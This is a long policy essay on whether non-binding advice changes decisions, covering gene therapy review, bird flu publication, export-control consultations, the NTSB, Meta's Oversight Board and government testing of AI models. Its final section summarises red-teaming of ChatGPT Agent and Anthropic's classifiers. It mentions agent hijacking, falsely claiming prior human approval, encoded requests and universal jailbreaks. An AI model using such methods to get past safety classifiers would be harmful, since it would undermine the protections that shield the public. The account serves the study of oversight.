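The working group asked RAC members whether they wanted their approval power back. When pressed, they said their main concern was that no patient should join a novel trial before the committee had discussed it. The group unanimously recommended a compulsory wait, which local biosafety committees would enforce by withholding their approval until the RAC had finished. Researchers who rejected the RAC's advice would have to explain why in writing. Others would still make the final decision, but the RAC's advice would come in time to be useful. By 2014, many of the early fears about gene therapy had faded, and the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) recommended limiting public review to selected trials.

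### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that could be misused. In 2011, it reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu, one by Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both teams had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. In December, the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main findings but leave out details that could help someone cause harm. Butler reports in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that the US government adopted this advice as its official position.

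The journals had still not published the papers when 22 experts met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 and concluded that the papers should appear in full. The researchers presented new data at the meeting and revised their papers. On March 30, the board reversed its position. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further clarifications. *Nature*'s editor said the journal would publish Kawaoka's paper as soon as possible, subject to any remaining legal or regulatory issues, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

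The advice therefore delayed publication by several months and probably led the researchers to explain their results more carefully, but it did not keep the findings secret. How much of this was due to the board is uncertain, because NIH had funded both studies and scientists have good reason to listen when the government that funds them asks them to wait.

Several things may also explain why the board changed its mind. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that they could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. Members had also heard a classified security briefing and seen unpublished data on the virus in the wild. The six dissenters still believed Fouchier's paper could directly enable misuse.

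The board's recommendations could not change the experiments, because the researchers had already done them. The board concluded that reviewers should identify such risks early in a project. A new US policy, released just before the March vote, applied that principle to government-funded research on H5N1 and other dangerous agents. The board's members considered the policy a first step. It may have affected later research more than the two votes affected these papers, but nobody seems to have measured that.

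### Committees that recommend stopping a trial

In many large clinical trials, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting the new treatment. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts, looks at the results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor decides. FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* traces the idea to a 1967 proposal by advisers to NIH, who thought people closely involved in a trial might not judge emerging problems objectively.

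Most accounts assume that sponsors nearly always follow a monitoring committee's advice, and they may be right, but it is hard to find a figure. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* comes closest. It covers 52 trials that ended early because they were unlikely to show a benefit. In 30 of them, the investigators stopped on the committee's advice. The committee made the decision in three, the sponsor in three and an executive committee in one, and 15 did not state who decided. These figures show that researchers often act on advice to stop, but not how often they refuse, because a trial that carried on against its committee's advice would not be in the sample. A compliance rate for all trials would also overstate sponsors' willingness to change course, since it would include advice to continue as planned.

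If sponsors do follow a committee's advice, they have better reasons to do so than most developers. The committee is often the only group that has seen the results separated by treatment, so its advice reflects information the sponsor lacks. A sponsor who ignored a safety warning would also risk the FDA halting the trial and have to explain the decision if more patients were harmed. To separate these motives, researchers would need the recommendations from both the trials that continued and those that stopped, and a record of what each sponsor did next.

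## Do export-control consultations change what is sold?

In export control, the advice mostly goes to the government that licenses a sale, whereas the committee that monitors a clinical trial advises the sponsor running it. The exporter usually sees only the result: a licence, a refusal or a licence with conditions. The government can block the sale with or without advice, so the effect of consultation depends on whether advice changes how the government uses that power.

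### How US departments argue over a licence

The US Commerce Department licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips and radars. In June 2026 it applied export controls to AI models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the license applications, and the US Code requires other agencies to take part in the decisions.

BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives the bureau nine days to decide an application or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite the legal basis, and BIS treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the application can go through four more stages.

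| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints | 14 days after recommendations are due |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | 11 days |
| President | The President | No deadline, but an application that is still unresolved must reach the President within 90 days of its registration |

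A department has five days to appeal each decision. An official in a post that requires Senate confirmation must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign any later ones. Suppose Defense objects to the sale of a machine tool that the other three departments want to approve. Defense can force two votes and lose both. The Secretary of Defense could then appeal to the President, but one machine tool usually won't be worth it. So a single department can delay a sale and use up senior officials' time, but it cannot stop the sale by itself.

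An amendment proposed in the House during work on the 2022 defence bill would have let any one agency's view dominate the process, according to *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Under the rules in force in March 2026, a majority could still outvote a dissenting department.

Advice can also change a sale that goes ahead. When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the exporter what changes, if any, would make it reconsider, and the exporter has 20 days to respond. BIS can pause the processing deadline while it negotiates changes with the exporter.

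### Conditions that disappeared

BIS processed 37,943 applications in 2023, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. It approved 85 percent of that year's applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The other 15 percent include applications that BIS returned because they contained errors or lacked information, as well as refusals. Other departments may still have influenced the approved sales by asking for conditions and getting them.

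Applications fell to about 30,500 in 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. The report's main text does not give the number of refusals, objections or appeals. The GAO auditors don't give the number of appeals either, but they found out what happened to some of the advice.

Defense officials reported seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. They had discovered this by chance while looking up old cases as precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven. It said the conditions on three of these repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and those on the other two covered goods or uses that were not part of the sale.

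If BIS is right, the conditions had not changed those five sales, and counting conditions would overstate the influence of the advice. If Defense is right that the conditions mattered, BIS overrode advice it had formally accepted. One side of the dispute chose the seven cases, so they cannot show how often this happens. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other departments before changing their conditions, and Commerce agreed.

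A count of objections would be misleading too. Officials told GAO that departments sometimes recommend denial just to start the dispute process, because it gives them information that BIS has not otherwise shared. The records could then show an overruled or withdrawn objection to a sale that the department never really opposed.

### Policy and delay

Policy changes can have a much larger effect than any shown in the consultation figures. BIS maintains an "Entity List" of foreign organisations that it considers security risks. According to BIS's annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to companies on the list, mostly to the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC. In the last nine months of 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS granted 16 new licences. The same departments reviewed applications under much the same procedure in both periods, so the procedure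 cannot explain the fall. The new administration's policy probably explains most of it. A suspension of licensing early in 2025, which lasted for months according to Transport Topics, may explain some of the rest.

The average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. BIS notes that this is well within the 90-day limit, but the average leaves out applications that are still pending. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (US-China Business Council, 2026), a survey of companies, includes reports of applications that had been pending for one to two years. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites reports that American companies had lost business while they waited.

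Delays change what is sold when a buyer gives up and goes elsewhere, even if no official has refused anything. But it would be a mistake to attribute this to the advisers. According to the letter, the delays come from BIS's leadership and the loss of about a fifth of Commerce's staff. In the survey, 47 percent of companies thought the other reviewing agencies largely followed their own procedures and timelines, while only 30 percent thought BIS did.

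### When another EU country has already refused

In the European Union, national governments license arms exports but must consult one another in certain cases. Article 4 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008), which binds the member states, requires a government that refuses a licence to tell the others and explain why. Another government considering an essentially identical sale within three years of the refusal must consult the government that refused. It may then approve the sale anyway, but must send a detailed explanation.

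Suppose Germany refuses to let a company sell rifles to a foreign police force, and a year later an Italian company applies to sell the same force similar rifles. Italy must ask Germany about the refusal. It might learn that the police had passed earlier weapons to a militia, or it might already know this and approve the sale anyway. The rule is meant to discourage countries from undercutting each other, and it relies mainly on the awkwardness of having to explain an approval.

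*Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (Council of the European Union, 2025) revised the agreement but left Article 4 unchanged. The governments also discuss arms exports in a working group, COARM, which cannot overturn their decisions, according to Telegrafi's *Old rules, new weapons*. Experts interviewed by Euronews (2026) suggested that binding rules could let COARM block high-risk exports.

Governments started 35 consultations in 2024, according to the Council of the European Union's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) on arms exports. That year they issued 31,444 licences and refused 104, although some countries count one licence several times. The report does not give the outcomes of the consultations, so it omits the most useful figure, the number of sales that one country approved after another had refused them. Comparing two of its tables gives a rough idea of that number.

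| Countries | Consultations they started | Licences they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 8 | 1 |
| Germany | 7 | 52 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 5 |
| Czechia | 4 | 5 |
| Belgium, Finland and Greece | 4 | 8 |
| Bulgaria, Denmark, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden | 7 | 0 |

Italy and the five countries in the last row together started 15 consultations and refused one licence, so most of those consultations probably did not lead to a refusal. Some applications may have been withdrawn, some decisions may have been delayed until 2025, and several consultations may have concerned the same sale. But the figures don't support the idea that a refusal by one country usually stops the sale in another.

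Governments have little reason to consult about a sale they already intend to refuse, so the 35 cases probably overrepresent sales they were inclined to approve. This makes a low refusal rate less surprising. If anyone could identify a refusal that followed a consultation, it would be fairly good evidence that the advice had influenced the decision.

Refusal counts also leave out exporters who never apply. According to the EU report, arms companies usually don't apply for a licence they expect a government to deny, so a low number of refusals does not show how strict a country is. Other countries' refusals may explain some of this restraint, but most of it is probably due to the company's own government, which can block the sale.

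### Holds and votes in Congress

Congress has a separate role in large sales of American weapons. The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify it of sales above a certain value and then wait, usually for 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and some other close allies. Before that notice, the State Department by custom shows the proposal to the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate committees on foreign affairs. Any of the four can ask questions and place a "hold" on the sale by withholding their agreement. No law requires the department to respect a hold, so it is advice that can delay a sale.

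Unlike consultation, a joint resolution of disapproval blocks a sale if both houses pass it and it becomes law. But the president can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds majority in each house to override the veto.

As of 2025, no congressional resolution of disapproval had ever stopped an arms sale. The closest recent attempt came in 2019, when the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for about $8 billion in arms, mostly for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both houses passed resolutions against some of the sales, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

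Congress has stopped or changed arms sales without enacting a resolution of disapproval. In 1985 it passed an ordinary law barring a sale of advanced weapons to Jordan until the following March unless Jordan and Israel had begun direct peace talks, and the Reagan administration shelved the sale. In 1986 the administration proposed selling Saudi Arabia about $354 million worth of missiles, including shoulder-fired Stingers, which opponents feared could end up with terrorists. The Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62. Reagan dropped the Stingers and vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. The sale of the other missiles, worth about $265 million, went ahead.

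Removing the Stingers was probably necessary to save the rest of the sale, which survived in the Senate by one vote. This is the clearest example of pressure from Congress changing the contents of an arms package, but Congress had the power to block the sale, so it is weak evidence about the effect of advice alone. The change was also partly a delay, since the United States sent Saudi Arabia some Stingers in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Buyers can go elsewhere too. In 1985, when opposition in Congress made a sale of American F-15 fighters doubtful, Saudi Arabia agreed to buy British Tornados.

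Congressional holds are easier to override. In February 2025, the State Department notified Congress of more than $7 billion in bombs, guidance kits and missiles for Israel, although Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had not agreed to the sale. In April, the Senate rejected two resolutions against arms sales to Israel, with 15 senators voting for each. Meeks had delayed the sale, but he could not change it once the administration stopped waiting for his agreement.

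This case became public because the hold failed. When a hold succeeds, the State Department may quietly shrink the proposal or never send it, and there may be no public record of what it first intended. A list of known holds would therefore tend to understate their effect. But a proposal that the department drops after a hold may have had other problems, such as a buyer short of money.

### What secrecy hides

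Testing whether consultation changes what is sold would require the exporter's original application, each adviser's recommendation and the final terms of the licence. Governments already have much of this information. The US Defense Department's licensing system holds the American departments' recommendations, and an EU database has recorded the results of consultations between member states.

Governments have reasons to keep export-control consultations private. An application can reveal a company's customers and prices, and a refusal can offend a friendly government. Article 4 requires EU governments to keep refusals and consultations confidential and not to use them for commercial advantage. Without this rule, they might share less with each other.

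A 2025 American law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on certain licence applications, including those for listed organisations in China. The report covers the applicant, the recipient, the goods, their value and whether BIS approved the sale, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025), but it is exempt from public disclosure. Congress could already have requested the same information, according to the law firm Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. Even if the reports leaked, those details would show what BIS decided but not what Defense or State had advised.

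Researchers could study export decisions even though the records are confidential. The European stress-test researchers worked from confidential records and published their results without naming any bank. With similar access to export records, researchers could compare applications that drew an objection from another department or country with applications for similar goods and buyers that did not. The comparison would be imperfect because, even among similar applications, objections would go mostly to the riskier sales.

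Without such access, the public evidence is mainly totals that don't record outcomes and disputes that somebody had a reason to publicise. These seldom show whether an official persuaded a colleague over the phone or was ignored. Consultation could be changing many sales or very few, and we cannot tell which from the published record.

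## What makes organisations act on advice they may ignore?

Export officials keep their advice confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often it works. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), by contrast, publishes its advice and publicly grades each recipient's response. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines, but it cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. Meta's Oversight Board is a useful comparison because it can order the company to act on single posts but can only advise it on policy. Responsible Care, a chemical industry scheme, is also useful because companies chose to join it and faced no compulsory outside checks for its first decade.

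### Ninety days to answer

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, and Congress made it independent of the department in 1974. It may not regulate transport or start enforcement action, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

The NTSB sends each recommendation to whoever could fix the problem, which may be a regulator, a manufacturer, a state or a trade union. When the Secretary of Transportation receives one, the U.S. Code requires a written response within 90 days. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for what it adopts and reasons for what it refuses, according to OpenJurist's *49 USC 1135*. In 2002, Congress passed another law, reproduced in the Code's notes, telling the department and its pipeline regulators to comply fully with this duty, presumably because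 some replies had been late or missing.

The department tightened its rules for handling NTSB recommendations in July 2026. *U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026) requires the department's agencies to answer urgent recommendations within 30 days, meet the NTSB at least quarterly and report serious disagreements to the Secretary's policy office.

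The NTSB can only ask most other recipients to reply. Its guidance for them, *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, starts with "Please respond." In the year to September 2025, its staff made 138 calls and emails to recipients who had not replied, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

The NTSB then classifies the response, using the definitions in its *Status Explanation*. It closes a recommendation as acceptable if the recipient did what the NTSB asked, did more, or met the same objective another way. It closes one as unacceptable if the recipient disagrees and more correspondence would not help, or if the recipient has taken too long. If the recipient refuses and persuades the NTSB that the recommendation was a bad idea, the NTSB labels it "reconsidered", so the refusal does not count as a failure.

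### What the acceptance rate leaves out

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable in 2025, which is an acceptance rate of 90 percent. The agency's *Safety Recommendations* web page gives 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88 percent. The counts are hard to reconcile, but the rates are close. An older NTSB table, *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), shows rates between 80 and 83 percent for every year from 1988 to 2008.

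These rates cover only closed recommendations, and closing one usually takes several years. At the end of September 2025, 1,143 were still open. The annual report shows how much leaving out open recommendations matters for the transport agencies and the Coast Guard.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable, 2025 | Closed as unacceptable, 2025 | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
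| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Other transport agencies and the Secretary's office | 8 | 0 | 26 |

By the usual measure, the highway safety agency accepted 100 percent of the NTSB's recommendations and the FAA accepted 60 percent. But the highway safety agency also has the longest list of unresolved disagreements. The FAA's rate is low partly because it gave final refusals, which let the NTSB close the files, so the measure favours agencies that avoid a final refusal. The railroad agency also scored 100 percent, but *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's analysis that found it had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations.

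Acceptance also does not show that the advice caused the change. In September 2022, a DHC-3 seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that a small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that controlled the plane's pitch. On the NTSB's recommendation, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, changed its manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair or take apart the mechanism. This is a real fix, but after a fatal crash the manufacturer had strong reasons of its own to make it. The NTSB did no formal studies of its recommendations' costs and benefits, according to its archived *Status Definitions* page.

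The rate also excludes changes that recipients make before the NTSB recommends anything. In May 2025, a light rail vehicle in Norristown, Pennsylvania, overshot its stop and hit the post at the end of the track. Working with NTSB investigators, the transit agency cut the approach speed at stations where the track ends from 15 miles per hour to 5.

### Advice that waited for the next accident

After two commuter trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB asked the railroad regulator to study whether to require automatic train control, which can stop a train if the driver misses a signal. The NTSB kept pressing for such systems for decades. In September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress made the technology compulsory on many lines the following month, and railways finished installing it in 2020.

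Such delays are fairly common in aviation too. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, a joint investigation with InvestigateTV, found that nearly 25 percent of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had either ended with the FAA's response rated unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. The second group is harder to interpret, because the later crash might have happened even if the FAA had followed the original advice.

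In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the local airspace in March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The NTSB's final report, a year after the crash, contained 50 recommendations, including that the FAA require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft are broadcasting. The NTSB had been urging its use since 2008.

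The FAA had to reply to these recommendations, but according to The Air Current, it was noncommittal on ADS-B In in its first formal response and said only that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" many of the others. In February, the NTSB (2026) complained that a House bill left out the ADS-B In requirement. By November, House and Senate negotiators had agreed to include one, although they were still discussing the military provisions (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

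The department had the same duty to reply to both pieces of advice, but it acted at once on one and hesitated over the other. Changing the rules around one airport costs far less than putting new equipment in thousands of aircraft. The equipment change moved forward when Congress, which can require it, took it up. The NTSB's earlier advice had not prevented the accident, but it gave legislators a worked-out proposal to use afterwards. It is impossible to tell from one case how much of this progress was due to the proposal and how much to the 67 deaths.

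### Orders about posts, advice about policy

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up and funds the Oversight Board. Since 2020, the board has taken users' appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Its rulings on those posts bind Meta. It also recommends policy changes, which Meta may reject but must answer publicly within 60 days, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*.

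A single case can produce both a binding order and advice. In September 2026, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take down deepfakes of two people, a local councillor in Scotland and a Muslim campaigner, and added nine policy recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The order covers a few videos, but the recommendations, if Meta adopts them, would cover everything people post under the same rules.

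Meta promised to carry out every Oversight Board ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law, so compliance with rulings should be close to 100 percent. *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025) reports that the board had also made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta had implemented 75 percent of them. That figure may include partial implementation, which the board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts alongside full implementation.

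*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) puts the number of recommendations Meta had responded to by December 2025 at 326. The appendix on progress over the previous six months lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and 2 as needing no further updates, so 24 percent of those listed were complete. This is lower than the 75 percent but does not contradict it, because the appendix seems to leave out most of the recommendations that Meta had finished in earlier years.

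Some recommendations changed policy. Meta ended its blanket ban on calling people on its list of dangerous individuals "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". But Meta had asked its Oversight Board for advice on that rule, so it was probably already considering a change. Instagram posts containing a protest slogan against Iran's supreme leader rose 29 percent after a 2022 decision, though unrest in Iran could have caused some of the increase.

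A 2023 case comes closest to isolating the effect of binding power. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, had threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video. Meta's Oversight Board issued a binding order to remove the video and a non-binding recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts. The reviewers and the facts were the same for both requests, but suspending a head of government risks a dispute with a whole country, and Meta might have resisted even a binding order to do so. Companies seldom give outsiders binding power over the decisions that matter most to them, so the binding requests will usually be the ones that are easier to accept.

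The acceptance rate also leaves out decisions Meta made without seeking advice. In January 2025, the company announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful content. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily.

### Companies that volunteered

Canadian chemical producers created Responsible Care in 1985, after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but faced no explicit penalty for failing to do so.

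Members' pollution fell in the following years, but so did that of chemical companies that had not joined. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the two groups using the emissions that factories must report to the US government, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for each factory's size and line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly.

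The companies that joined tended to be already polluting more than similar companies that stayed out, possibly because poor performers gain the most from a respectable label. This self-selection arguably strengthens the finding, since dirty factories usually have cheaper improvements available and might have been expected to catch up even without a scheme. But members' factories may have been dirtier because they were harder to clean. If non-members copied the codes, the comparison would also understate what the scheme achieved.

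Later research agreed about pollution but not about accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that joining the scheme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants outside it. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same researchers found that joining reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69 percent. To correct for self-selection, both papers use influences on a company's decision to join that should not affect the plant directly. If those influences do affect the plant directly, the estimates are wrong.

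One explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and, as Bhopal showed, damages the whole industry's reputation, while most of the harm from legal emissions falls on other people. The codes may have helped managers prevent accidents they already wanted to avoid.

The trade association, by then the American Chemistry Council, reformed the scheme in 2002 to require members to have outside auditors certify their management systems and to publish performance measures. The data in both 2013 papers end in 2001, so their results describe the scheme before this reform. Certification checks whether a company has procedures for managing pollution, not whether it pollutes less.

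### Replies, follow-up and choice

A duty to reply seems to produce reasons more reliably than action. Among recommendations that the NTSB closed in 2025, the transport agencies and the Coast Guard, which must reply, accepted 36 of the 43 addressed to them, or 84 percent. All other recipients, most of which the NTSB could only ask for a reply, accepted 77 of 82, or 94 percent. The agencies' lower rate probably reflects harder requests rather than the duty itself, because the NTSB often asks regulators for new rules, which are slow and contested, and asks companies for changes to manuals or training.

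Agencies can give weak reasons when they respond to advice. The FAA gave almost the same answer, about how it interprets the term "aerial work", to three recommendations from 2019, one of which asked for national safety standards for air tours. In response to another recommendation, it cited a staff bulletin it had sent out before the NTSB made that recommendation. But because the FAA had to answer, Congress and the public can see that the answers were weak. US agencies also have to respond to public comments on an environmental impact statement, and can be similarly evasive.

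How reviewers treat silence also matters. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, says it may close a recommendation as unacceptable if the recipient doesn't reply within 270 days. Without such a rule, a recipient can avoid a bad mark by never answering.

The NTSB and the Oversight Board both publish their advice, so comparing them cannot show what publication adds. Responsible Care published little about individual members before 2002, and members' pollution did not improve faster than non-members'. The scheme also lacked outside inspectors and penalties at the time, so any of these three gaps could explain the result. When the US government publicly called some insurers' rate increases unreasonable, the insurers mostly kept them, which suggests that publicity alone has little effect.

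There is better evidence that follow-up makes organisations act. The NTSB keeps a disagreement open for years and goes back to the recipient, and Meta reports on its unfinished recommendations every six months. De Havilland Canada's three changes did not receive their final grade until April 2026, more than three years after the crash. The strongest evidence is that the banks supervisors questioned most also reduced their risk most. But reviewers who follow up may get more done because they care more or have more staff, and the bank supervisors also had legal powers.

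The effect of independence is harder to judge. The NTSB answers to neither the transport department nor the companies it investigates, while Meta pays for the Oversight Board, yet both report that recipients accept most of their advice. Reviewers with similar acceptance rates can still ask for different things, since one that depends on the developer may avoid asking for anything expensive. The Oversight Board sometimes makes such requests anyway, as the Hun Sen recommendation shows. Finding out whether independence changes what reviewers ask for would require comparing their recommendations on similar problems.

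Meta chose its reviewer, helped write the rules and could decide how much power to give away, whereas the transport department did not choose to have the NTSB examine it. The largest of the other social networks have not followed Meta's example, so we can learn little from its record about how a less willing company would treat the same advice. Responsible Care shows that joining a scheme willingly does not guarantee action either, because companies can join for the reputation it gives them.

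## What have voluntary tests of AI models changed?

AI companies choose whether to let governments test their models, much as chemical companies chose whether to join Responsible Care. But government testers examine the product itself. Two companies have published detailed accounts of what they changed after the tests. Nearly all the documented changes are repairs to safeguards, and there is little evidence that outside testers have altered a decision to release a model.

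### Who tests, and on what terms

British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI agreed there to cooperate on testing. By spring 2024, AISI had tested an advanced model before its release, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2026, it had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, and it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

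Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and had a budget of about $10 million in 2026. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta, which had joined the Bletchley agreement, is not among the five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

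Testers see far more than ordinary users do. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the British institute: prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some restrictions removed, internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that detect dangerous conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. Anthropic gave the American and British institutes similar access, including a list of weaknesses it already knew about. But companies do not tell the British researchers how they train their top models.

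Neither institute can stop a release. The US government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, but that power belongs to another part of the Commerce Department. A company can also decline to give an institute its model, as Anthropic reportedly did with AISI in September 2026.

### Two flaws fixed in a day

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites for a person. CAISI had early access to it and kept attacking it after the release. The testers found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. When they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one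 business day of hearing about them.

This is unusually good evidence that advice changed a product. OpenAI had released the agent without finding the flaws, and it fixed exactly what the testers reported within a day. OpenAI might have found the flaws later on its own, so the advice got them fixed sooner, possibly before an attacker noticed them.

The advice was also easy to take, because OpenAI wanted a secure product and could fix the flaws without withdrawing or postponing anything. CAISI had early access, but the testers attacked the product in earnest only after its release, so the flaws still reached the public.

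The British institute worked with OpenAI for longer, from May to August 2025, on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers, which are AI programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

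According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, the testers could still find a method that worked against the whole system, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings that would probably have led OpenAI to ban an ordinary attacker. The improvement is unlikely to reflect a change in the testers' skill, because the same testers attacked the same company's safeguards over a few months. But OpenAI's own staff and other outside partners also tested the safeguards, for more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns, and AISI's share of the improvement is unknown.

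### A redesign at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes attacked successive versions of the company's classifiers, before and after the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They got past early versions by falsely claiming that a person had already approved the content, and by disguising or encoding their requests. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised and coded requests.

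One attack led to a larger change. The testers developed a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past safeguards for almost any harmful request. Anthropic decided that patching this one method would not be enough and restructured its safeguards against the whole class of attack. This was a redesign of the defences around the model, not of the model itself. Anthropic also lists a jailbreak that the testers' automated system had recently produced, which it was still using to improve its safeguards.

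Government knowledge made the biggest difference where companies could not easily get it elsewhere. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic reported that it was already running the classifier on real conversations. A private company would have struggled to judge on its own which nuclear questions are dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

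### Accounts from the parties

The companies wrote these accounts and chose the examples. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomes them and directs readers to the companies' websites for details. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* relies on the same two posts for what the companies changed, but adds the view of Md Raz, a researcher at New York University, that commercial models are becoming harder to jailbreak.

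Both sides also have reasons to present the work as a success. Success makes the companies look responsible, and the institutes need the companies' goodwill to get the next model. Unlike the US National Transportation Safety Board, AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. When CAISI announced its 40 evaluations, it mentioned "voluntary product improvements" but did not describe any. The public would probably not hear about it if a company rejected a recommendation, so outsiders cannot calculate even an acceptance rate.

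### How long the safeguards hold

AISI's own measurements provide evidence independent of the companies' descriptions. In December 2025 it reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Every system it tested was still vulnerable, and protection varied greatly between systems. In May 2026, its testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

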